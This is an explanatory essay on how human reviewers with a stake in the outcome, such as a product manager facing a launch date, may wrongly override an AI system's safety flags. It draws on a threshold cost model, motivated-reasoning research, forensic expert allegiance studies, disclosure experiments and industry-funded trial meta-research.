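# Human reviewers with a stake in overruling an AI system's safety warnings

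## What it means to overrule a cautious finding

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen items such as scans, transactions and written reports for danger. The system either passes an item or issues a cautious finding, or flag, which marks it as a possible danger that somebody should stop, report or examine. A flag rarely settles the matter alone. A person reviews it and may uphold it, by accepting it and acting on it, or override it, by making a decision that departs from it. This review is harder to rely on when the reviewer or their employer stands to gain from overriding.

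*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case from radiology. An AI tool analyses head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability that the patient is bleeding. A radiologist reviews the flags alongside the images and decides whether to act or to override the tool. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and nobody involved gains by calling a bleeding patient healthy.

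Suppose a maker of household appliances collects incident reports from customers and repair shops, and an AI system sorts them into "hazard" and "no hazard". A "hazard" report goes to safety engineers, who may hold up sales until they understand the fault. A product manager may overrule the system before the report reaches the engineers. The manager knows the product well, but also has a launch date for the new model, and every open hazard report puts that date at risk.

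If the manager changes "hazard" to "no hazard", that is a downward override, which treats a case as safer than the system found it. Making a downward override is also called clearing the flag. A change from "no hazard" to "hazard" is an upward override. The system can err by raising a false alarm, which is a flag on a safe case, or by a miss, which is a dangerous case it fails to flag. An override can correct or introduce either kind of error. Clearing the flag on a harmless report removes a false alarm, while clearing it on a kettle that does catch fire creates a miss that the system had avoided. The manager's stake is the launch date. A stake is anything the reviewer or the reviewer's employer gains or loses by the decision, such as money, deadlines, reputation or career. Overrides show a one-way skew when they go much more often in one direction than the other, whatever the cause.

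### Why a person may overrule the system

The most practical reason to let people overrule warnings is that clearing false alarms keeps the system usable. Dangerous cases are usually rare, so a system tuned to miss few of them will also flag many safe ones. A manufacturer that held up sales over every flag would soon start ignoring them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the neglect of a useful aid "disuse". *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, notes in its review of that field that false alarms often cause disuse.

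Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use the case of policing to argue that human review is workable when a narrow tool produces a score or a classification, because the reviewer can judge whether the output makes sense in a wider context without checking the machine's workings. The product manager may know, for instance, that a smoking charter came from a batch of prototypes that never left the building, and that one fact can be enough to overrule a label. But Relins and Birks think this approach fails when a general-purpose model writes a long analysis, because a reviewer can find an error in it only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out again. Checking a page of fluent reasoning properly therefore takes about as much work as the system was supposed to save, and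 a manager in a hurry can accept or reject it without doing so.

Another principle is that people should be able to correct machines. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning AI models with a written specification, lists first among its core safety principles a ban on undermining legitimate human oversight, including the ability of legitimate principals (the people entitled to direct a system) to adjust, correct, retrain or shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for structured human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The European Union's AI Act also requires that the overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or override an output, though *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed many of these duties to 2 December 2027.

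All of this assumes that reviewers use their power to reduce risk. Gaube and colleagues include that assumption in their definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks. By that definition, a manager who clears a flag to save a launch date is not exercising oversight, even though the action is the same as clearing a false alarm.

### Deferring too readily, and dismissing for gain

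Much of the research on human review concerns people who trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching and thinking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A product manager with automation bias would uphold a plainly mistaken flag, and would leave a report of an electric shock among the "no hazard" cases because the system put it there.

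Automation bias is well documented in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26 per cent. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) isolates the effect in a comparison of military cadets with the general public. Participants first identified an object unaided, then received advice that contradicted their answer. The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if the advice was wrong and the participant switched to it. The same design can also detect the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice.

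Reviewers' incentives may partly explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online pieceworkers for tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias had experts doing work that matched their own jobs. The survey concludes that much of the bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review properly. The thirteen studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, and several of the nine also used harder, predictive tasks. But a good part of the evidence comes from people who were indifferent to the answer, so it is a poor guide to how people behave when they want a particular one.

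A manager with a launch date to meet wants the finding to be "no hazard", and so has good reason to accept with little scrutiny the reports that the system has passed and to look hard for faults in the ones it has flagged. This behaviour resembles automation bias on the passed reports and algorithm aversion on the flagged ones. The overall rate of agreement between reviewer and system mixes the two and may look normal, in which case only the direction of the disagreements hints that something is wrong.

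Automation bias and self-interested overruling also need different remedies, which can work against each other. Against automation bias, researchers recommend "cognitive forcing", which includes asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Others recommend training in scepticism towards AI outputs. But the product manager is already inclined to doubt a flag, and a manager who must decide first can still choose the convenient answer. Changing who decides, or what they gain from the decision, would help more. Independence doesn't cure automation bias, however, because a reviewer with nothing to gain can still rubber-stamp whatever the system produces.

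### What oversight research asks of a reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used account of good oversight. A reviewer is effective, on this account, if and only if they have causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (which exhaustion or intoxication can remove), and fitting intentions (wanting to mitigate the risk while giving other people's interests due weight). The product manager meets the first three conditions, but their intentions are in doubt.

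Sterz and colleagues recognize the problem of conflicting interests. They give the example of a human-resources manager who must oversee a hiring system for fairness while also inviting only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. They also observe that the AI Act has little direct equivalent of fitting intentions, since the law deals much more with what people do than with why they do it.

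Later work has built mostly on the other conditions. Gaube and colleagues ask whether reviewers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether they have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene. A reviewer's stake could matter at several points in their framework, because they grant that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect how people interpret the evidence. But where they discuss incentives directly, their example is a productivity target that rewards accepting AI outputs quickly.

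In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each. The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to make and contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues treat fitting intentions as a matter of motivation and engagement, which better-designed work can sustain. That is a sensible way to address boredom, but the product manager is not bored and may already be highly motivated, because they have a stake in overruling the warning.

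In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot exercise independent judgment. They note that such a reviewer may lack the right incentives, as well as time, expertise, evidence or authority. But their list of what organisations should test omits incentives and adds "organizational protection". Such protection helps a reviewer who wants to resist pressure from above, but does little about one who shares the aims behind that pressure.

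*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes two measures that explicitly address incentives. Under "role separation", nobody who benefits from the approval of an AI output should oversee it. Under "incentive alignment", employers should drop targets that discourage scrutiny and reward good oversight. Both measures are aimed at reviewers who gain by approving the AI's output. Read literally, the role separation rule would let the product manager keep reviewing, since the manager gains when somebody rejects the output. One of the paper's monitoring proposals also focuses on excessive agreement. It treats a decline in a reviewer's rate of disagreement with the AI as a sign of growing acquiescence, so a manager who clears flags at a steady rate all year would pass.

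*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines oversight as a target for attackers. It argues that bribery undermines fitting intentions because money or other self-serving interests displace the reviewer's original goal. A manager reviewing a warning can have a self-serving interest without any attacker being involved, because their superiors have set a launch date.

This emphasis is understandable, because most of these authors have in mind a machine that may do harm and a person who may prevent it, so they worry about the person giving in. A cautious flag reverses these roles, since the machine's output guards against the harm and the person can remove it. The authors also discuss the employer's own interest only briefly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relays the argument that AI developers' incentives conflict with thorough risk assessment, and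 lists how far companies meet their voluntary safety commitments as an open question.

### Three explanations of a one-way skew

Suppose the manufacturer's records show after a year that the manager cleared many flags and made almost no upward overrides. If the manager only saw flagged reports, the skew isn't evidence of anything, because the manager had no chance to override upward. If the manager saw both flagged and unflagged reports, three explanations remain.

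The system may be too cautious. Perhaps it flags any report that contains the word "hot", including complaints about coffee. Any competent reviewer would clear those flags, whether or not they had a launch date to meet, and the system is what needs fixing. The caution may also be deliberate. A reviewer upholds a flag only when the probability of danger is above some threshold, and designers who worry about missing real dangers may have the system flag cases well below that threshold, expecting a person to clear most of them. In that case, a large number of downward overrides is a sign that the arrangement is working.

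The reviewer may have better information. For example, the manager may know about the prototypes, or remember that engineers fixed the fault last spring. In this case too, the clearances are right, and the useful response is to add that knowledge to the system or to the reports it reads.

Another possible explanation is that the reviewer's stake affected the result. In that case, the reviewer cleared some warnings that a disinterested person with the same information would have upheld. Better software or more training in the product will not fix this. A stake can also make a reviewer too cautious. If a company blames its safety engineer for every accident but never for a delay, the engineer has a reason to uphold warnings that should be cleared.

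All three can be true at once, and the last two often occur together. The person who knows most about a product is very often the person whose career depends on it, so a company that removes the manager to eliminate that stake may lose the knowledge too. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023), a theoretical paper on algorithms that advise human decision-makers, describes the same difficulty for the algorithm. People may have both private information and biases, and an algorithm that tried to correct only the biases would first have to separate them from the information. The paper calls this a difficult task in general that requires assumptions about what the person knows and wants. A count of overrides doesn't show either, so to tell the explanations apart, the manufacturer would need to learn what became of the cleared cases or have someone without a launch date to meet judge the same reports.

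## How a stake in the outcome changes a reviewer's decision

A manager with a launch date to meet may correctly judge that a kettle is dangerous and clear the AI system's warning anyway, because doing so benefits the manager. Or the wish to launch on time may influence the manager's judgment, leading to a sincere belief that the kettle is safe. Many real cases probably involve some of each, but the two causes call for different remedies. A penalty can deter a reviewer who recognizes the danger, but it has much less effect on one who sees no danger.

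### When clearing a flag pays

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is dangerous, *L* the harm if a dangerous case gets through, and *c* the cost of a false alarm, such as the sales a company loses while engineers take apart a sound kettle. Clearing the flag has an expected cost of *pL*. Upholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because the delay is a waste only if the kettle was safe. Upholding is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

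*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

Suppose a miss causes a loss of 100 and a false alarm causes a loss of 5, in any unit. The threshold for upholding a flag is then 5/105, or 4.8 per cent, so a reviewer should uphold a flag even if 19 out of 20 flags like it turn out to be false.

That sum counts the costs to everybody. The manager's own costs are different. The delay hits the manager's project, so the manager bears all of *c*. Most of the harm from a fire falls on customers and on the company, and the manager bears only a share of it, *s*. This share covers whatever makes the harm matter to the manager, including blame, the risk of dismissal and ordinary concern for the people who buy the kettle. Clearing the flag also brings a gain, *b*, such as a bonus for launching on time, whether or not the kettle is dangerous. For the manager, upholding still costs (1 − *p*)*c*, but clearing now costs only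 *psL* − *b*. The manager upholds the flag only if

*p* > (*c* + *b*) / (*c* + *sL*).

If the manager bears a fifth of the harm and gains 3 by clearing, the threshold rises to 8/25, or 32 per cent. It helps to change one thing at a time:

| Reviewer's position | Calculation | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bears all the harm, gains nothing by clearing | 5/105 | 4.8% |
| Bears all the harm, gains 3 by clearing | 8/105 | 7.6% |
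| Bears a fifth of the harm, gains nothing by clearing | 5/25 | 20% |
| Bears a fifth of the harm, gains 3 by clearing | 8/25 | 32% |

With these numbers, the bonus does less damage than the fact that other people suffer most of the harm. If a company abolished only the bonus, its manager would still clear flags that had a 19 per cent chance of being correct.

If a kettle has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, upholding the flag has an expected loss of 4 and clearing it has an expected loss of 20, so the flag should stand. The manager's own expected loss is also 4 for upholding the flag, but only 1 for clearing it (a fifth of the expected harm, less the gain of 3). The manager can therefore prefer to clear the flag while judging the risk correctly and caring about customers.

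If *b* is larger than *sL*, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent and the manager upholds no flags, however good the evidence. In the example, this happens when the gain is more than 20. A fall in *s* has the same effect. A manager who expects to have changed jobs before any fire is discovered might bear only 2 per cent of the harm, and a gain of 3 would then be enough for them to reject every flag.

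A company can correct the threshold by penalising the manager for each dangerous case they clear. The expected penalty, *F*, adds to the harm that the manager already bears, so the threshold becomes (*c* + *b*) / (*c* + *sL* + *F*). Setting this equal to *c* / (*c* + *L*) and solving gives

*F* = (1 − *s*)*L* + *b*(*c* + *L*)/*c*,

which in the example is 80 + 63 = 143. The 80 is the harm that the manager did not bear before. The 63 cancels a gain of only 3, and it has to be 21 times as large because the manager collects the gain on every clearance but pays the penalty only on the dangerous ones. At the correct threshold, that is one case in 21.

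The figure of 143 is an average that already allows for the chance that a dangerous case is never traced. If the company traces only one in ten of the dangerous cases the manager cleared, the penalty for each traced case must be 1,430, more than 14 times the harm. Few employers could impose that on an employee. Taking away the gain first would reduce the expected penalty needed to 80. Too heavy a penalty is also harmful, because it pushes the threshold below 4.8 per cent and the manager starts holding up sales over trivial reports.

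A reviewer who reasons like this makes the wrong decision only in cases between the two thresholds. Below 4.8 per cent, clearing the flag is correct, and above 32 per cent even this manager upholds it. A moderate stake therefore leads to wrong clearances in doubtful cases, where a clearance is also easiest to defend.

### Reasoning towards a wanted answer

In the model, the manager knows *p* and acts on it. In practice, the manager has to estimate *p* from a customer's complaint and perhaps a photograph, and may want the estimate to be low. Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, often without noticing.

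In an influential paper, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept it only if they can find enough support. Their search is biased because they look through their memory for facts and rules that favour the answer they want. They don't notice that a different wish would have brought other facts to mind, so they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

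In one set of experiments that Kunda reviews, researchers led some people to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The researchers then asked them to recall their own past behaviour, and those who had heard introversion praised recalled more introverted behaviour, and recalled it faster. The effect had limits, since extraverts who had heard that introversion was better still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did. A manager who wants to launch may likewise remember the smoking prototype that never left the building and forget the two kettles that customers sent back in March, but will have trouble explaining away a video of a kettle on fire.

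In the model, motivated reasoning lowers the reviewer's estimate of *p* but does not change the threshold. If the true probability is 20 per cent but the manager has come to believe it is 3 per cent, the manager will clear the flag even after the company has corrected the penalties and brought the threshold back to 4.8 per cent.

Penalties might still help if they made people think more carefully. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer of several common errors. This worked only if they were told before they saw the evidence; telling them just before they gave their judgment had no effect. A company that plans to audit clearances should therefore say so before the manager opens the report. But those participants had no reason to prefer one answer over another, and careful thought may not be enough when people want a particular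 answer. In another experiment, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, but also rated them more favourably than the others.

Motivated reasoning also affects how long people keep checking. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment that the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom the unchanged strip was bad news waited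 longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test again.

A manager who closely checks only the hazard reports that the system flags will find many of its false alarms and almost none of its misses. Each check, such as calling the repair shop or asking for another photograph, may be sensible. But nearly all the manager's corrections will overrule warnings, even if the manager never misreads any evidence.

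### The objection from honest beliefs

Unequal scrutiny can also be rational. People who feel well have good reason to doubt that they have a rare deficiency, and a surprising result is worth checking again whatever they hope. Ditto and Lopez chose at random what the colour would mean, but this did not separate hope from expectation, since most people both hope and expect to be healthy. Kunda calls this kind of criticism the most damaging that research on motivation faced in the 1970s. Critics showed that people's existing beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning, and some theorists concluded that experiments could not settle which explanation was right.

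Two reviewers can honestly reach opposite decisions about the same flag if they disagree about how common real dangers are. Suppose the system flags 90 per cent of dangerous kettles and 10 per cent of safe ones. A manager who believes that one report in 200 concerns a real danger should, after a flag, put the probability at about 4 per cent. That is below the correct threshold of 4.8 per cent, so the manager clears the flag. An engineer who believes that the figure is one in ten should put the probability at 50 per cent, and upholds it. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believed. It is harder to tell whether the manager's belief comes from ten years of handling kettles or from wanting them to be safe.

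Kunda's reply draws partly on experiments in which people argued for a view they did not hold and then moved towards it. They shifted only if they felt a tension that they could not attribute to another cause, and a theory based only on prior beliefs does not explain why that tension would matter. This is decent evidence that motives matter, but it's rather indirect. A more direct test is to give some people a stake at random, without giving them any information about the right answer. The two groups then start with the same beliefs on average, so any systematic difference between their judgments must come from the stake.

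Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments of this kind on legal disputes. Students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motor accident, read the same file, predicted what a judge would award and tried to reach a settlement. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, and the wider the gap within a pair, the less likely the two were to settle. In one version, some students learned which side they were on only after they had read the file. Their predictions were closer together and more of them settled, which is hard to explain by prior beliefs and suggests that the stake had affected how the others read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. It is difficult for a company to have managers read the evidence before they acquire a stake, because they have usually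 known the launch date for months before the first hazard report arrives.

### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Forensic psychologists resemble a safety reviewer much more closely than students in a mock lawsuit, who know they are playing a part. They advise courts and lawyers on how dangerous an offender is, and have a professional duty to be objective. In American trials over whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences, experts for the two sides often score the same offender on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which has a conventional cut-off of 30 points. According to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*, prosecution experts in such trials gave an average score of about 24 and defence experts about 18.

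That gap does not prove that working for a side changes an expert's judgment, because lawyers choose their experts and experts choose their cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that the more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence in capital cases. As in the objection from honest beliefs, defence experts may already have tended to give low scores before the defence hired them.

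In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to a side at random, so that no one chose who worked for which side. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment instruments, on condition that they came back a few weeks later to score case files for 100 dollars each. A lawyer told the 108 who returned that the files belonged to sex offenders facing long-term confinement. The lawyer told half of them that they were working for the prosecution and the other half that they were working for the defence, and spoke to them for about 15 minutes in terms suited to that side. All the experts then scored the same three main files, and some scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

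On the three main files, the prosecution group's average PCL-R scores were about three points higher than the defence group's. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists count as a large effect. The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a court would. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that normal variation would produce in fewer than 3 per cent. Most pairs differed by less than six points, so the effect was far from universal. The experts' experience and specialty made no difference to the effect.

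The other instrument, the Static-99R, requires less judgment. An expert scoring the PCL-R has to decide, among other things, how an offender relates to other people, while the Static-99R is based mostly on facts such as age and earlier convictions. Its scores showed a smaller bias in the same direction, with prosecution scores more than two standard errors higher in 18 to 20 per cent of pairs, as Pacific Standard reports.

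Strict rules for scoring can also leave reviewers free to choose how they interpret the score. The survey described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* asked 109 experts how they present Static-99R results to a court. Experts interpret a score by comparing it with the reoffending rates of a reference group, which they choose themselves. Those who usually worked for the defence favoured ways of reporting that conveyed the lowest possible risk. The survey did not assign sides at random, so honest differences of opinion may explain part of this preference. Still, a company that gives its product managers a strict scoring form for hazard reports should ask who decides which earlier products count as comparable.

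The experts in the Murrie experiment had only a mild stake. They earned the same fee whatever score they gave, and their contact with the lawyer was brief. A manager whose career depends on a launch has far more at stake. However, the lawyer may have influenced the experts through argument as well as by giving them a side, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. It does rule out the explanation that lawyers had picked experts who already agreed with them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that the experts knew about bias in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own. According to Pacific Standard, when the researchers sent the experts their scores, the older ones blamed the younger ones and those in public service blamed those in private practice.

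Later experiments have had less consistent results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess the credibility of witnesses. Each received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then read the same ambiguous file about suspected child sexual abuse. Their ratings of the allegation, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly by side. But when they listed the evidence that had influenced them most, the defence group chose more items that counted against the child's statement than the victim's group did. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1 and only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047), in a sample smaller than the 206 people originally planned. On this evidence, a stake may change what people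 notice without changing their verdict.

Otzipka and Volbert also tested a remedy. Half of the participants used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method from intelligence work in which the analyst lists all the evidence in a grid, marks whether each piece fits each possible explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to the participants' ratings or choice of evidence. They filled in the grid themselves, so whatever had drawn their attention to one kind of evidence could also have affected what they entered. Earlier attempts to make experts consider alternative scenarios had similarly little success. McAuliff and Arter, whose research Otzipka and Volbert review, found allegiance mainly in cases where the evidence did not clearly point one way. Both calculation and self-deception are therefore likely to do the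 most harm when it is unclear whether a flag is correct.

In all of these experiments, people judged a file, a test strip or another person without seeing a finding from an AI system. A flag from such a system might restrain a manager, because it puts a contrary opinion on record before the manager has said anything. It might also make self-deception easier, because everybody knows that these systems raise false alarms, and a manager can readily justify clearing a flag on the grounds that the system is oversensitive.

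### Why declaring the conflict may not help

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Doctors declare payments from drug companies and financial analysts declare their employers' holdings, so that the people they advise can discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether this works, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

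The experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Others, the advisers, examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one condition, the advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator learned of this in only one of those two conditions. Every adviser also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. The jars held $18.16 on average.

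| Average, in dollars | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

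Disclosing a conflict of interest made the advice worse. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested 3.32 dollars more than they privately believed, and advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested 7.10 dollars more. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but by less than 2.50 dollars on average, while the advice had risen by 4 dollars. They were less accurate than estimators who did not know about it. They also earned less, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

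The private estimates help to distinguish deliberate exaggeration from self-deception. They were slightly higher among advisers with a conflict, which might mean that some had come to believe their own advice, but the difference was not significant. Most of the exaggeration was therefore deliberate. That may not hold for professionals with more at stake in thinking well of themselves, but researchers can use the same method to study reviewers. They can ask each reviewer for a private probability estimate, pay for its accuracy, and compare it with the reviewer's decision.

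Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons disclosure backfired. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to act in their own interest once they have given a warning, which Cain calls moral licensing. In the threshold model, moral licensing lowers *s*. Concern for the customer helps restrain the manager, and declaring the conflict relieves some of it.

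The coin experiment had a weakness because students tended to underestimate how much money was in the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth and discounting it made their estimates less accurate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment, with 261 people, that used four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between 175,000 and about 200,000 dollars. The advisers had better information about prices, worked with the same estimator for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. They suggested about 204,000 dollars on average when interests were aligned, 236,000 with a hidden conflict and 255,000 with a disclosed one. The psychologist Sunita Sah later repeated the study, and disclosure again made the advice more biased. She found little or no effect on the recipients' estimates, but when she combined her results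 with the original ones, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can improve advice. In experiments by Koch and Schmidt, advisers gave less biased advice after disclosure when they could build a reputation and recipients got feedback. Church and Kuang found a similar effect when recipients could punish bad advice, as did Sah where there was a strong norm of putting the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers often knew the narrow range in which the true value lay and gave advice outside it, so feedback exposed them as liars. In medicine, they argue, biased advice is usually plausible and often sincere. Cain is defending his own findings, but the explanation fits the details of the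 experiments, and Church and Kuang acknowledge that their sanctions would be less effective where bad advice might be the result of bad luck. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and gave advisers a reputation to protect, and they conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse.

People who clear safety warnings are usually more like Cain and Banker's doctors than advisers whose lies are discovered in the next round. A manager who clears a doubtful hazard report about a kettle can nearly always give a respectable reason, and if the kettle catches fire a year later, the fire may look like bad luck.

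Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that declared conflicts reduced readers' trust in economics papers by an average of 30 per cent. But a colleague in the same room is harder to ignore than a paper. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes a "burden of disclosure", in which people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Cain and Banker explain that people don't want to seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. A junior engineer whose manager says "I should mention that my bonus depends on this launch, but I think the kettle is fine" may find it harder to object than if the manager hadn't mentioned the bonus.

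A more basic difficulty with relying on disclosure here is that all these experiments left the decision with someone other than the person with the conflict. A manager with the authority to clear a flag makes the decision personally, so a box on the override form that says "I have an interest in this product" gives nobody else the chance to discount the manager's judgment. Disclosure can help only if the form goes to someone with the information and standing to judge the report again.

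## What studies of research funding show

People in the experiments with forensic files and coin jars had a small stake for a short time. Evidence on larger and longer-lasting stakes comes mostly from medicine, where companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Lundh and Hróbjartsson (2019), in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, put industry's share at 40 per cent of all clinical trials and 69 per cent of drug trials. A company that sponsors a trial of its own drug is in much the same position as the manager with a launch date. It gains if the drug turns out to be safe and effective, and its staff often have some control over how the evidence is collected and interpreted.

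Meta-research is the study of how other research is done and what biases it. Bero (2018), in *Meta-research matters*, explains why it is needed. A careful reader can see that one trial was badly randomised, but only a comparison of many trials can show how much bad randomisation matters. For example, trials that fail to conceal which treatment the next patient will get overestimate effects by about 10 per cent. Researchers measure funding bias, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor, in the same way. They collect similar studies, such as trials of one class of drug, sort them by who paid, and compare how often the results and conclusions favour the product. Most trial reports declare their funding, so the sorting is usually easy. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, counts hundreds of these comparisons since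 the mid-1990s.

### Sponsored and independent trials compared

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review covers 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, which by Sismondo's count compared more than 8,000 trials. Its main measure is the risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

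| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Harms results favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

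If 60 in every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 in every 100 sponsored trials did. Cochrane graded the evidence as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions. Nineteen papers also compared effect sizes. Their findings were mixed, and they reported their data too differently for the results to be pooled.

The harms estimate is the highest of the three ratios for favourable findings, but it is inconclusive. It rests on four papers, and Cochrane graded the evidence as very low quality. The interval is compatible with sponsored studies reporting reassuring safety results anywhere from about a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often. Cochrane's summary calls the harms results "similar", while Bero, one of the review's authors, lists the figure among those that favoured the sponsor. There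 is too little data to support either interpretation. This is unfortunate here because a reviewer who clears a safety flag is making a judgment about harm.

Cochrane also found no difference between the two groups of trials in how well they generated their random sequence, concealed the allocation of patients, followed patients up or avoided selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored trials were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). Anyone who graded the trials with a standard checklist would therefore have rated the sponsored ones at least as highly, even though they favoured the product more often.

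### How a sound trial can mislead

A checklist of methods covers how researchers carried out a trial, but a sponsor can influence the findings before the trial starts and after it ends. The sponsor can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival, which makes its own drug look better even if the trial is perfectly randomised. It can also leave unfavourable trials unpublished. Bero suggests both as reasons for the gap.

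Bias can also enter when someone interprets the results. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean they matched in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. Researchers call this kind of distortion "spin". Common forms include playing down a result that was not statistically significant and describing an association as cause and effect.

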